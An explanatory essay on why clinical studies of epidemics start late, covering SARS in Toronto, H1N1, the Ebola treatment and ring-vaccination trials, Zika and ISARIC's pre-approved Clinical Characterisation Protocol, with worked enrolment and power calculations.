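# Research protocols and data systems prepared before a crisis: epidemics from 2009 to 2026, and what AI safety would need

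## Why studies of an emergency start too late

Research preparedness means arranging scientific studies of an emergency before it begins. The idea comes mostly from epidemic medicine. Doctors facing a new infection have to choose treatments at once, but studies of which treatments work often take longer to organise than the epidemic lasts. Studies of the 2009 influenza pandemic, of Ebola in West Africa and of Zika all started late for this reason. Health researchers have since tried to get study plans approved years ahead, and to build record systems that let them answer questions within weeks. People who investigate serious failures of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem, because the companies that built the systems hold much of the evidence.

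An early example is Toronto's 2003 outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a lung disease then new to medicine. Health workers recognised the outbreak on 13 March. Many doctors gave their patients ribavirin, an antiviral drug with known toxic effects and no proof that it helped. On 23 March a group of them decided to run a randomised trial, which would assign patients by chance to ribavirin or a comparison treatment. The first hospital ethics board approved the trial on 28 March, and the national regulator approved it on 31 March.

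Eight days from decision to permission is very fast, but many people fell ill in that time. Muller, McGeer and colleagues (2004) report in *Clinical Trials and Novel Pathogens* that, of the 249 people who fell ill in that outbreak, 62 did so before the decision and another 87 during the eight days. One of their lead investigators was then hospitalised with SARS. By the time the trial was ready, the outbreak seemed to be over, and a second one centred on a hospital where the team had no ethics approval.

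### Set-up time and what fills it

Set-up time is the time from deciding to run a study to its first usable observation, which in a trial means the first enrolled patient. A team spends this time putting in place the four parts of readiness: a study plan, permission, data, and funded staff. It can have any of these and lack the others.

The plan, or protocol, sets the question, which patients qualify, the treatment and dose, the outcome to measure, and the number of patients. With a new disease, much of this is guesswork. Muller and colleagues chose a ribavirin dose close to the one doctors used for haemorrhagic fevers. The number of patients a trial needs depends largely on the death rate, and estimates of the SARS death rate in Toronto went from 30% to 3%, then to 6.5%, then to 17%.

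A study needs permission from an ethics committee, usually from a drug regulator, and then from every hospital, which has to confirm that it has the capacity and sign a contract. The contracts can be the slowest step. *Regulatory delays in a multinational clinical stroke trial* describes an EU-funded trial with more than 80 sites in nine countries. The median time from the first regulatory submission to the opening of a site was 784 days, and the site contract alone took 194 days. In an Irish survey, almost a third of respondents said that contracting had taken one to three years (*An investigation into the factors affecting investigator-initiated trial start-up in Ireland*).

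Then somebody has to design the case report form, which records each patient's data in a standard format, and find people to fill it in on a crowded ward. A study can use existing hospital records instead, but it needs access to them. Jeremy Farrar, a tropical medicine specialist, told Yong (2012), in *Ready, Set, Trial*, that in an outbreak one team may see 20 patients in Vietnam and another 30 in China. Researchers can't combine the data from those patients properly unless both teams recorded the same things.

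Staff and money are often the first things a study has to wait for. A trial needs nurses, pharmacists and data managers, the people an epidemic is about to overwhelm, and a funder to pay them. Funding and ethics approval usually take several months each, one after the other, according to *Guillain-Barré syndrome in times of pandemics*. *Failure of a Multi-Centric Clinical Trial Investigating Neoadjuvant Radio-Chemotherapy* describes an extreme case, a German trial in pancreatic cancer. The team waited about two years for a funding commitment and another year for the money to be released. The sponsor's rules allowed it to apply to the ethics committee and the regulator only after the final funding decision, and those applications took 21 months.

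Most trials are quicker than that. For commercial drug trials in the UK that applied for approval between April and September 2025, the median time from application to first participant was 122 days, down from 169 a year earlier, according to *UK Clinical Research Delivery key performance indicators* (2026). These figures exclude the time a team spends designing the study and finding the money.

### A worked example

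Suppose that an epidemic follows a logistic curve: the total number of cases grows exponentially at first, then more and more slowly, and levels off. The total doubles every seven days in the early phase, and new cases peak on day 70, when half of all cases have occurred. By day s, the share of cases that has already occurred is 1/(1 + 2^(−(s−70)/7)). Long before the peak that is very nearly 2^((s−70)/7), which doubles every seven days, as it should. The share still to come is the remainder:

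1/(1 + 2^((s−70)/7))

If a study starts on day 14, the exponent is −8 and 1/(1 + 1/256), or 99.6%, of the cases are still to come. If it starts on day 112, the exponent is +6 and 1/65, or 1.5%, are still to come. Suppose the epidemic puts 100,000 people in hospital and the study enrols one in ten of those admitted after it starts. It would enrol about 9,960 patients if it started on day 14 and about 154 if it started on day 112.

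The number of patients a study loses with each week of delay varies greatly over the epidemic. Moving the start from day 14 to day 42 reduces enrolment by only about 550 patients, because few people are ill yet. Well after the peak, each further week of delay roughly halves the number of patients left to enrol. Cutting set-up time from sixteen weeks to six therefore gains a team nearly all the patients it could enrol, and cutting it further to two weeks adds few. A trial that applied for approval on day 0 and took the UK's median of 122 days to set up would enrol 58 people. One that just met the British government's target of 150 days would enrol about four.

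Whether a study has enough patients depends on its statistical power, the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. *Baseline results of a living systematic review for COVID-19 clinical trial registrations* gives the numbers of patients a two-group trial needs for an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a treatment that cuts deaths by a quarter. The table compares these numbers with the epidemic above.

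| Death rate without the treatment | Patients needed, both groups together | Latest day the trial can start |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,010 | 74 |
| 20% | 1,812 | 85 |
| 30% | 1,080 | 91 |
| 40% | 712 | 95 |
| 50% | 494 | 99 |

No row comes near day 112. Even a trial that enrolled every patient from that day on would have only 1,538, too few for a disease that kills one in five hospital patients. A power of 80% is also a modest standard. The statisticians of RECOVERY, a British trial of treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19, wanted 90% power, a stricter test of significance and the ability to detect a smaller benefit, a reduction in deaths of about one-fifth. *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial* (Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues, 2022) reports that this took 2,000 patients on a drug and 4,000 on usual care. In the example, a trial of that size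 has to start by day 65, before the peak. According to the Center for Global Development's *Research in the Time of Ebola* (2017), a US National Academies committee on the Ebola trials also advised starting early.

### What the example leaves out

A study that starts too late for an epidemic's first wave may still be able to recruit patients in a later one. RECOVERY, a trial of Covid-19 treatments, recruited more than 400 patients a day at the first British peak, in April 2020, and more than 500 a day at the second, in January 2021. A team that missed the first peak would have had a larger epidemic to study nine months later. But researchers cannot count on a larger second wave. Toronto's second SARS outbreak was smaller than its first because hospitals had learned to control the disease.

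Results from a second wave also come too late for patients treated before it. RECOVERY announced in June 2020 that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen. Knowlson and Torgerson (2020), in *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*, estimated that the announcement saved about 260 lives in British hospitals in the month that followed, when the first wave was nearly over.

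Their figures also show that the example's enrolment rate is realistic. About 115,000 people had entered British hospitals with COVID-19 by 8 June 2020, and RECOVERY had enrolled 11,303. But the rate varied between hospitals from 3% to 80% of eligible patients, so a team that starts late can also make up time by enrolling a larger share. Late in the epidemic, doubling that share makes up for about one week of delay. Knowlson and Torgerson estimate that low enrolment led to about 2,880 avoidable deaths, assuming that a trial which enrolled half of all patients could have reported on 9 April. That date is too early, because RECOVERY counted deaths over 28 days and took its first patient on 19 March, so no patient would have completed the follow-up by then.

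Seven days is also a long doubling time. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* gives estimates of 2.3 to 7.4 days from eleven early studies of COVID-19. If cases double every three and a half days, only 6% of the epidemic's cases are still to come when a trial starts two weeks after the peak, compared with 20% if they double every seven days.

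An earlier start is not always a gain. If the Toronto trial had opened on time, it would have tested a high dose of ribavirin that doctors were about to abandon because of its side effects. Within a year, Muller and colleagues concluded that the drug no longer merited a trial. They thought steroids did, and suggested that a steroid trial be designed and approved before any return of SARS.

### What haste produces

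An unprepared team with a ward full of patients tends to choose whatever study needs the least set-up. Often that is an observational study, in which researchers record what happens to people whose treatment they did not assign. It needs no drug supply and no system for allocating patients. But if doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients, more of the treated patients may die even if the drug helps. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, and can do it well with large and detailed records, but assigning treatment at random also balances the differences they haven't measured. The weakest observational studies have no comparison group. If a hospital treats 30 people and 25 recover, such a study can't show how many would have recovered without the treatment.

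The other shortcut is to run a small study at one hospital, with one ethics committee and no outside contracts. This was the more common fault in early 2020. *The worldwide clinical trial research response to the COVID-19 pandemic* covers 689 COVID-19 trials from the first 100 days. Three-quarters were randomised, but the median planned size was 120 patients, and 110 of the trials tested only the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine. By early July only 35 had finished.

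Hutchinson, Klas and colleagues (2022), in *How informative were early SARS-CoV-2 treatment and prevention trials?*, examined 500 trials from the first half of 2020. Of the 194 that they could judge on all their criteria, 30% were well designed, not redundant and able to recruit. That figure is probably too low, because most of the trials that failed on design did so because doctors or patients knew who was getting the drug. The same was true of RECOVERY, which changed practice worldwide. Their finding on recruitment is more convincing: 113 of the 500 trials could not enrol patients on anything close to the planned scale or schedule.

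Fretheim (2021), in *COVID-19: underpowered randomised trials, or no randomised trials?*, defends small trials, arguing that the choice is often between an underpowered trial and none, and that reviewers can pool the small ones later. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Study Size on COVID‐19 Treatment Outcomes*, compared large and small trials of the same treatments. Pooling worked fairly well for steroids, where the 11 small trials together gave nearly the same estimate as the one large trial, only less precisely. It failed for plasma from recovered patients, where the 29 small trials, pooled, suggested that plasma cut deaths by about a fifth, but the nine large ones found practically no effect. Across 25 such comparisons, the small trials tended to favour the treatment more than the large ones did. Pooling reduces chance error, but it does not remove the bias that arises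 if trials with disappointing results are less likely to be published.

### The claim and its rival

Supporters of research preparedness argue that a team that settles its plan, permissions, data and staffing in advance can start before the peak, without settling for a weaker design than it would use in quiet times. Opponents argue that capable institutions can improvise fast enough. They expect a plan written years ahead to fit the actual emergency badly, and would rather spend the money on good hospitals, regulators and research staff who are busy every day.

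The RECOVERY trial is the best evidence for the rival view. According to Sandercock and colleagues, its investigators began drafting the protocol on 9 March 2020, submitted it on 13 March and enrolled the first patient on 19 March, ten days after they started. The trial went on to enrol more than 45,000 people in two years.

It is less clear how much of this was improvised. According to *Large simple randomized controlled trials*, the design drew heavily on ISIS-2, a 1980s heart attack trial that kept the work of enrolling a patient to a minimum. The COVID-19 trial ran inside a national health service and later used its existing records to follow patients. Part of the speed also came at the expense of other research. The share of British studies that opened within 60 days of approval fell from 49% in 2019 to 30% in 2020, as the system turned towards COVID-19.

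Other countries were slower than the UK even when they ran the same trial. *Hurdles for the Delivery of Multinational Randomized Clinical Trials* follows one trial through 16 countries during the pandemic. The median time from approval of a new part of the trial to its first patient was 26 days in the UK and 116 days elsewhere, and slow hospital contracts were among the main causes. A shared protocol did not make up for missing agreements, which counts against preparing only a plan. The result gives some support to both claims, since Britain's advantage could have come from arrangements already in place or from institutions that were good at making them quickly.

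*Addressing challenges for clinical research responses to emerging epidemics and pandemics* (Sigfrid, Maskell and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 76 articles on the obstacles to research in epidemics, most of them about Ebola or the 2009 influenza pandemic. Many of the articles recommended protocols and hospital agreements approved in advance, but the reviewers found no formal evaluation of any of the proposed remedies.

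## 2009 to 2016: studies of H1N1, Ebola and Zika that missed the peak

### H1N1 influenza

H1N1, a new strain of influenza, appeared in North America in the spring of 2009. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic on 11 June 2009 and declared it over on 10 August 2010. Researchers had no shortage of patients. In some affected regions, 20 to 27% of people were infected, according to *Offering patients more* (Rojek and Horby, 2017).

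*Compassionate drug (mis)use during pandemics* reports that published studies describe more than 33,000 courses of treatment given to people in hospital with H1N1, but that fewer than 600 patients took part in a registered trial with published results. None of those results came out before the pandemic ended. Rojek and Horby, who seem to have counted more broadly, found two trials published by then.

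Even a single trial with six hundred patients would have been too small. By the figures in the previous section, nearly half of untreated patients would have to die for a trial of that size to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-quarter reduction in deaths. Influenza kills far fewer hospital patients than that. So doctors came out of the pandemic without trial evidence on whether antiviral drugs such as oseltamivir (Tamiflu) saved lives in hospital. They had mostly case series and observational studies of past records. The Canadian protocol for the *Collaborative H1N1 Adjuvant Treatment pilot trial (CHAT)*, a proposed test of a cholesterol drug in intensive care, acknowledged that little was known about what might help the critically ill.

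Researchers could study treatments for severe influenza outside a pandemic, because seasonal influenza makes three to five million people severely ill every year. But Rojek and Horby point out that few large trials have measured whether treatment keeps those people alive or out of intensive care.

Even studies that involved no drug were slow to set up. Sigfrid and colleagues include in the H1N1 research a Canadian study that only recorded what happened to people with severe respiratory infections. They report a median start-up time of 335 days. Ethics boards took a median of 43 days to approve the study, but hospitals took 276 days from receiving the protocol to signing a data-sharing agreement. In France, the investigators in a trial of steroids for H1N1 pneumonia concluded that they could have started a month earlier, before the peak, if the scientific, financial, regulatory and ethics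 reviews had run at the same time and local pharmacists had prepared the drugs.

Britain was faster and opened a national trial within 12 weeks. Under an emergency policy, officials sped up funding and approvals, and research staff moved over from other work. In the previous section's example epidemic, 12 weeks would still be two weeks after the peak.

### Ebola: five treatment trials

The West African Ebola epidemic, which lasted longer than most outbreaks, began with one child in Guinea in December 2013. Laboratory tests identified the virus in March 2014, and WHO declared an international emergency on 8 August. On 7 September, when the epidemic was about at its peak, a French-led team decided to run what became the first registered treatment trial. The trial enrolled its first patient on 17 December. By then WHO had received reports of more than 18,600 cases, about 65% of the final total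 of 28,616 given in *Integrating Clinical Research into Epidemic Response* (2017), a review of the Ebola trials by an expert committee of the US National Academies.

Setting up the trial therefore took 101 days. But the decision to run it came more than five months after the virus was identified, and according to the National Academies, nobody had seriously considered research in the first six months of the outbreak. A dormant protocol could have shortened the set-up but not the wait for somebody to activate it. Even a team able to start on the day of the decision would only just have caught the peak.

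The table gives the dates and enrolment recorded by the National Academies.

| Treatment | Country | Planning began | First patient | Patients enrolled | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favipiravir | Guinea | September 2014 | December 2014 | 126 | Earlier patients |
| Brincidofovir | Liberia | September 2014 | January 2015 | 4 | Earlier patients |
| Plasma from survivors | Guinea | November 2014 | February 2015 | 99 | Earlier patients |
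| TKM-130803 | Sierra Leone | September 2014 | March 2015 | 14 | Earlier patients |
| ZMapp | Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone, US | September 2014 | March 2015 | 72 | Randomised control group |

No trial started before the local peak, and all but one started long after it, according to the Center for Global Development (CGD) account of the committee's findings.

The first trial, JIKI, tested favipiravir, a Japanese influenza drug. Sissoko, Laouenan and colleagues (2016) report in *Experimental Treatment with Favipiravir for Ebola Virus Disease (the JIKI Trial)* that before the trial could open, they had to build a consortium, write the protocol, raise money, negotiate with the manufacturer, find sites, seek approval from three ethics committees, design the case report form and the database, and ship the drug. Much of this work does not depend on where an outbreak happens.

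Every patient in the trial received favipiravir. The team planned to continue until it had 60 adults who had started treatment within three days of their first symptoms, which would give it an 89% chance of detecting a fall in mortality of 20 percentage points. Of the 126 patients it enrolled, 53 arrived in two bursts totalling six days. After that, recruitment was slow, and the rural clinics closed as the outbreak ended in their areas. The team stopped in late May 2015, when the one remaining centre had not admitted a patient for seven weeks.

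The trial had no control group, so the researchers had to compare its death rate with that of earlier patients. They first set a benchmark of 55% mortality for everyone, based on the records of 540 people treated in the same region. Two weeks into the trial, they obtained virus measurements for those 540 people and found that the odds of death were eleven times higher in patients with a lot of virus in the blood. They replaced the single benchmark with two for older children and adults: 30% for those with less virus and 85% for those with more. In the trial, 20% of the first group and 91% of the second died. The 20% death rate would have looked like a large benefit against the original benchmark, but both figures are compatible with the treatment having no effect.

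Later measurements showed that patients had less of the drug in their blood than the team had aimed for (*Favipiravir pharmacokinetics in Ebola-Infected patients of the JIKI trial*), so the trial does not rule out favipiravir either. The trial still changed practice, because Guinea's government extended the use of the drug after the investigators presented interim results in February 2015. According to the National Academies, favipiravir then became part of standard care in the Guinean arm of the ZMapp trial. This made the comparison less clear in the only randomised treatment trial of the epidemic.

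An Oxford-led team planned to give the antiviral brincidofovir to up to 140 Ebola patients at a treatment unit in Monrovia, Liberia's capital. Planning took about four months, which is quick for a trial that needed approval from three ethics committees, a regulator and a health ministry. But by January 2015, new cases in Liberia were becoming rare. The team enrolled four patients, all of whom died. On 30 January the manufacturer, Chimerix, ended its Ebola programme and withdrew from the trial.

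The drug was probably a poor choice anyway. In *Experimental Treatment of Ebola Virus Disease with Brincidofovir*, Dunning, Kennedy and colleagues (2016) explain that the dose was probably too low because they had based it on the wrong part of the molecule. As with ribavirin in Toronto, starting earlier would mainly have produced a disappointing result sooner. That would have been useful, but writing a protocol in advance could not have shown them which drug to test.

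**ZMapp**, a mixture of three antibodies, had saved monkeys infected with Ebola. The US National Institutes of Health and its partners planned to randomise 200 patients, half to ZMapp with the best available care and half to that care alone. They opened the trial in March 2015, when Liberia went two weeks without a case. They enrolled 72 people, 54 of them in Sierra Leone. Mortality was 15 percentage points lower with ZMapp, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 36 points lower to 7 points higher. The investigators calculated a 91.2% probability that ZMapp was better, below the 97.5% threshold they had set.

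The other two trials were inconclusive. Eleven of the 14 patients given TKM-130803 died, and the team stopped the trial. It could not tell whether these patients had been sicker than earlier ones. The plasma trial found no significant benefit in 84 patients, but the researchers had not measured antibody levels in the plasma before giving it.

The five trials enrolled 315 patients, over a hundred more than the ZMapp trial needed to reach its target. Rojek and Horby write that several trials instead competed for patients as cases ran out. Applications to Guinea's national ethics committee rose fourfold. Partners spent weeks to months drawing up contracts with one another, which Rojek and Horby call especially needless because most of the partners and most of the points in dispute were predictable.

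### The dispute over randomisation

Four of the five teams did not use a randomised control group because they thought it would be unethical or unworkable. Sissoko and colleagues give both reasons. Ebola patients often arrived as families, and the team could not accept drawing lots to decide which members got a drug that might save them. Very sick people would not have understood the procedure. There were also rumours of secret experiments and organ theft at the treatment centres, and some of the tension had turned violent. A trial that seemed to withhold treatment might have kept more people away. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity that ran many of the centres, opposed control groups in vaccine trials on similar grounds.

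There was also a statistical case for leaving out the control group, since a trial can show that a very good drug works without one. The Oxford team designed the first stage of its trials to be almost certain of detecting a drug that raised survival from 50% to 80%. A drug that looked only promising would go on to a randomised trial. This was a sensible way to look for a very effective drug, but it was unlikely to identify a drug that saved one patient in ten. The National Academies committee also doubted that doctors would agree to randomise patients once somebody had called a drug promising.

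The committee thought randomisation was ethical and that more of the trials should have used it. Nobody knew whether the drugs helped or harmed, so randomisation did not deny the control group a known benefit. Ebola's death rate had ranged from 25% to 90%, and care improved during the epidemic, so earlier patients were an unreliable comparison. The change of benchmark in the JIKI trial is strong evidence of that unreliability.

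The objection about withholding treatment was also weaker for drugs in short supply. In November 2014 there were about 150 courses of ZMapp, with another 100 in production, so nearly every patient would go without it with or without a trial. But the manufacturer of favipiravir could supply 10,000 courses free of charge, so a control group would have gone without an available drug.

The evidence that patients would have accepted randomisation is less decisive than the committee suggests. The committee notes that the ZMapp trial recruited in all three countries, but that trial ran while the wards were emptying, and the committee itself attributes the recruitment partly to changed circumstances. In the autumn of 2014, when the JIKI team had to decide whether to randomise, wards were crowded and villagers were frightened. Better evidence came in 2018, when doctors in the Democratic Republic of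 the Congo randomised Ebola patients during a large epidemic.

Whichever side was right, this argument should have taken place before the epidemic. WHO convened meetings on trial design in late September, October and mid-November 2014, while thousands of people were falling ill. Most of the points raised there would have been just as clear in 2012.

### The Guinea ring vaccination trial

Vaccine researchers had a head start because some Ebola candidates had been tested in monkeys in the decade before the outbreak. British regulators authorised one first-in-human trial in four working days. But no large trial opened until February 2015, partly because manufacturers did not yet know what dose to use.

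A conventional vaccine trial enrols many people and waits for some of them to catch the disease. The Ebola vaccine trial in Liberia was to enrol 28,000 people and compare two vaccines with a placebo. Cases in the country dwindled, and the trial stopped at 1,500 people, which was enough to study safety and antibody responses but not whether the vaccines prevented the disease.

In Guinea, a group including the government, WHO and MSF based the design of its vaccine trial on the campaign that had eradicated smallpox. Whenever a new Ebola case appeared, the team listed a "ring" made up of the patient's contacts and the contacts of those contacts. It randomly assigned half of the rings to be offered the vaccine at once and the other half 21 days later, and offered it only to adults.

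The team counted only illnesses that began between 10 and 30 days after enrolment. People who fell ill sooner had probably caught the virus before the vaccine could work, and by about day 31 the people vaccinated late would be gaining protection too. Between those times, if the vaccine worked, only the rings vaccinated early were protected. The team eventually offered everyone the vaccine, which made the trial acceptable to many who had rejected the use of a placebo.

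This design suited an epidemic that was dying out. Each new case led the team to the people most likely to catch the disease, so they did not have to guess where it would go next. Between April and July 2015, with few cases left in the country, about one eligible person in 190 in the delayed rings fell ill during the three-week window. The trial could also use the contact tracing that health workers were already doing. This was unusual, because research on patients normally comes after the public health response and is separate from it, as Rojek and Horby (2016) complain in *Modernising epidemic science*.

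Of the 2,108 people who were vaccinated immediately, none fell ill in the window, compared with 16 of the 3,075 eligible people in the delayed rings. Newspapers reported the resulting efficacy of 100%, which had a confidence interval from 69% to 100%. The National Academies committee objected that this figure leaves out the third of eligible people in the immediate rings who did not get the vaccine. If they were more exposed to Ebola than those who did, the figure overstates the vaccine's efficacy. When everybody is counted as randomised, there were 7 cases in the immediate rings and 16 in the delayed rings, an effectiveness of 65% with a confidence interval from −47% to 91%. The committee concluded that the vaccine probably gave some protection, but that its true efficacy could be very low or zero.

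That seems too cautious. If the vaccine did nothing and the people who took it were simply at lower risk, the immediate rings should have had about the same rate of cases as the delayed ones. That would have meant roughly 17 cases, all among the 1,104 unvaccinated people, but there were seven. Chance could still explain the gap, since the cases fell in only four immediate rings and seven delayed ones, but selection alone does not explain it well. Regulators in Europe and the United States approved the vaccine in 2019.

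The committee's argument about the trial's early end was stronger. In July 2015 the independent board monitoring the data advised the team to stop delaying vaccination, because the interim results looked good and new cases were becoming rare. The team then vaccinated another 1,677 people in 19 rings without delay and saw no cases among them. Those rings added little evidence about how well the vaccine worked, because there were no delayed rings to compare them with and the epidemic was nearly over.

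### Zika

Mosquitoes spread the Zika virus, which usually causes a mild illness or none but can damage the brain of a fetus. After a large outbreak in Brazil in 2015, WHO declared an international emergency in February 2016 and ended it that November. Cases then fell steeply. CGD reported in August 2017 that a vaccine trial was forced to move to more heavily affected areas, and that even there the virus was spreading too little for the trial to have much chance of success.

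As a made-up example, suppose a trial gives 2,500 people a vaccine and 2,500 a placebo. If 4% of unprotected people catch Zika in a year, the placebo group will have about 100 infections, enough to show clearly that a good vaccine works. If the rate falls to 0.1%, the placebo group will have two or three, too few to show much about the vaccine.

Such a fall does more damage to pregnancy cohorts, which follow women to learn how often infection harms the baby. These studies can estimate the risk only if enough women are infected while pregnant and enough of their babies are affected. If one infection in ten causes harm, a cohort of 5,000 women would include about 20 affected babies at the higher infection rate and probably none at the lower one. To make up for this fortyfold fall in infections, the study would have to enroll 40 times as many women.

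Researchers also could not easily test a Zika vaccine by vaccinating the people around each case, as the team in Guinea had done for Ebola. Most people with Zika have no symptoms, so many cases go unnoticed. Mosquitoes spread the virus, so the next person infected may have had no contact with the previous one.

### What held the studies up

Sigfrid and colleagues screened 2,678 articles published between 2008 and July 2018 for their review of obstacles, and kept 76. Twenty of these were editorials, comments or other opinion pieces, and few of the 76 contained measurements of delay. The review is mostly a record of researchers' complaints, but the complaints are consistent and fit the four parts of readiness fairly well.

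- **Study plan.** Teams spent a long time writing protocols and getting them agreed. They had no accepted view of which designs suited an emergency, and no common standard for collecting data.
- **Permission.** Investigators faced several ethics committees with different forms, which sometimes gave different answers about the same study. Speed was possible here: a WHO subcommittee reviewed Ebola protocols in six days on average. Agreements with hospitals and other institutions often took longest, as in the Canadian study.
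- **Data.** Infection control sometimes kept paper records from leaving the ward. Some researchers held on to their data for fear of losing credit, and some affected countries found that other countries stored data about their own patients.
- **Staff and money.** Approval of funding sometimes took longer than the outbreak. Research fell to unpaid staff on top of their normal work. Before a vaccine trial in Sierra Leone could enrol 8,000 health workers, the team had to renovate buildings, import freezers and install satellite internet.

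Researchers made many of these complaints in 2009 and again in 2014. The reviewers say this happened partly because funding runs out as interest in an epidemic wanes, and partly because no one is clearly responsible for acting.

Public trust does not fit under any of the four headings, and it is hard to build before an outbreak. Before the JIKI trial opened, its team set up a board of local political and community leaders and held 19 meetings with 326 treatment centre workers. A team can budget for meetings like these and train people to run them in advance, but it can't hold them until it knows where the outbreak is.

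## 2011 to 2019: study protocols written and approved before the next epidemic

Efforts to shorten these delays began well before the Ebola epidemic. In November 2010, three months after the H1N1 pandemic officially ended, several medical research funders met in Bethesda, Maryland, to discuss gaps in the study of influenza and similar diseases. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, then invited 20 clinical research networks to London in February 2011. One participant told Yong that many networks did not know what the others were working on. The networks agreed to cooperate and launched ISARIC, the International Severe Acute Respiratory Infection Consortium, in December 2011.

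Jeremy Farrar, its first chair, said at the launch that epidemiologists, modellers and virologists had improved their response to epidemics since SARS but clinical researchers were still slow, according to CIDRAP's *New clinical research consortium to tackle pandemic threats* (2011). He told Yong that probably nobody had thought of preparing studies in advance, or that anyone who had would have expected funders to refuse because epidemics are rare and their timing is unpredictable.

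ISARIC's *Governing Framework* (2011) set a 12-month deadline for an "on-the-shelf" protocol for a new respiratory threat, with standard definitions, several levels of data collection and rules for sharing data. It set an 18-month deadline for at least two protocols for randomised treatment trials that could run between pandemics. ISARIC released the first version of its observational plan, the Clinical Characterisation Protocol, in 2012.

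Researchers could write a plan for a disease that nobody had yet seen because doctors ask much the same first questions about any severe new infection: what the symptoms are, who is most at risk, how long patients stay infectious and how many die. Farrar's model was the way US health officials investigate a salmonella outbreak, by reusing the plan from the last one.

### The Clinical Characterisation Protocol

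The study is observational, and hospital staff take samples of blood and other material where they can. The British version of August 2014 covered adults and children in hospital with a severe infection of public health concern (ISARIC, 2014). A patient with a respiratory infection had to have a fever and at least one respiratory symptom. For diseases such as Ebola, patients had to have a sudden high fever and either known contact with a case or at least three symptoms from a list.

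The 2014 text's entry criteria admit people with a suspected infection, but other passages restrict the study to proven cases. This inconsistency would matter in a new epidemic, because no infection can be proven until a laboratory test exists. The international version of early 2020, *ISARIC/WHO Clinical Characterisation Protocol for Severe Emerging Infections* (Baillie, Semple and Carson), lets each local team decide whether to wait for a test result.

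It is a tiered protocol, so a hospital can join at whatever level it can manage.

| Tier | What the hospital collects |
|---|---|
| 0 | Clinical information only |
| 1 | Clinical information and one set of samples on the day of enrolment |
| 2 | Repeated samples during the illness, and again three and six months after enrolment |
| 3 | Additional blood samples to measure drug levels |

ISARIC added Tier 0 to the British version in 2014, partly because drawing blood from Ebola patients is dangerous for staff and sometimes for the patients. A hospital can also move down a tier as an outbreak grows. ISARIC expected hospitals to study the first patients most closely and collect less from later ones, when wards would be full and the research questions would have changed.

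At Tier 2, staff take samples every other day for two weeks, then weekly for up to 100 days, then at the two follow-up visits. Few hospitals could keep that up in an epidemic, so ISARIC ranked the samples: day 1, day 3, day 9, the follow-up visits, then day 5. A hospital that covers only the first four priorities still has samples from the start of the illness, its later course and the recovery. Hospitals with equally limited means will have samples from the same days, so researchers can compare them. The protocol also sets a daily blood limit by body weight, with 15 millilitres for an adult and 0.8 for a baby under four kilograms.

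Staff enter the clinical information on a case report form. ISARIC wrote separate forms for respiratory infections and haemorrhagic fevers, and a shorter core form for hospitals with few resources. Staff replace names with code numbers before the data leave the hospital.

Many of the patients are too ill to consent, so ISARIC told staff to ask people before they deteriorate. If a patient can't decide, a consultee, such as a relative, may say what the patient would have wanted. Staff must ask again if the patient recovers the ability to decide, and must withdraw anyone who then refuses. A patient who is willing can join immediately, since the earliest samples are often the most useful. Baillie and colleagues added that a study using only anonymised information from routine care may not need consent.

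They also provided for an internal pilot, in which a hospital collects only routine information but still asks for consent, to test its procedures.

### Approvals, contracts and copies

WHO's ethics committee approved the master protocol on 25 April 2013, according to *Liver injury in hospitalized patients with COVID-19*. An undated Global Health Training Centre page, which mentions Ebola, describes the protocol as still under review, probably because ISARIC had sent the committee an amended version.

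After WHO approves the study, investigators in each country must still obtain ethics approval and funding before any hospital can start it, as ISARIC's guidance for researchers, *Clinical Characterisation Protocol*, explains. A country that has not done this before an epidemic does not yet have permission to carry out its plan.

In England and Wales, an Oxford ethics committee approved the study in 2013, as did all 150 acute hospital trusts, the bodies that run general hospitals in the National Health Service. England's public funder of health research gave the study urgent status so that the funder's local research networks could put it ahead of other work in an outbreak. But the approvals had to be kept up to date, and in August 2014 the investigators were seeking local approvals for a version of the study they had just widened. They planned to recruit for three years initially. Judging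 by its reference number, Scotland's ethics approval appears to date only from 2020.

The British investigators also dealt with the contracts, which had taken a long time in earlier studies. Samples were to go from many hospitals to several laboratories and universities, and each transfer would normally need its own agreement. ISARIC attached a standard agreement to the protocol and listed what each laboratory intended to do with the samples. A trust that approved the study also accepted this agreement, so it did not need a separate contract for samples or data.

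Anyone may copy and alter the international protocol for non-commercial use if they credit ISARIC and share their version on the same terms. Doctors in Hanoi had an adapted version, the University of Oxford's *Emerging Severe Acute Respiratory Infection (SARI) in Northern Viet Nam* (2013), ten days before WHO's ethics approval. ALERRT, an African research network, later produced its *Clinical Characterization Protocol for COVID-19 disease* for teams seeking quick ethics approval in their own countries. A free protocol does not by itself make a study fast, since ALERRT's timetable still allows three months for set-up.

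### What can be settled in advance

| Decision | Settled in advance | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Hospital patients with a severe infection of public concern | Which infection, and what counts as a case |
| Data | A core form and the tiers | Each hospital's tier and any extra questions |
| Samples | Days, order of priority and blood limits | How far down the list each hospital goes |
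| Consent | Who may speak for a patient, and when to ask again | Local law and language |
| Treatment | Staff record what doctors give | Every choice of treatment |
| Number of patients | Nothing | As many as possible |
| Sharing | Hospitals own their data and must agree to any pooled analysis | Which later studies may use the data and samples |

The settled decisions depend mostly on ethics, law and hospital routine, which change little from one infection to the next, while the open ones depend on the disease or on how busy the hospital is. The versions mark the open decisions differently. ISARIC used phrases such as "according to local resources" in the British text. Baillie and colleagues kept nearly all the general wording and specified the disease in a single entry criterion, which was admission mainly because of suspected or proven infection with the new coronavirus. ALERRT printed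 "[insert country]" wherever a national team had to fill in its own details.

An observational study can leave the number of patients open, because each additional patient makes its estimates a little more precise, and it can leave treatment to the doctors. A trial needs a treatment to test and enough patients to detect its effect, and the Toronto team found in 2003 how uncertain both can be. Trial designers can still decide in advance how to add a drug, when to drop one, and how strong the evidence must be before they stop. The designers of REMAP-CAP, a pneumonia trial with provisions for a pandemic, did this, while other British teams got influenza studies approved and put them on hold.

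### WHO's Blueprint and the first few cases

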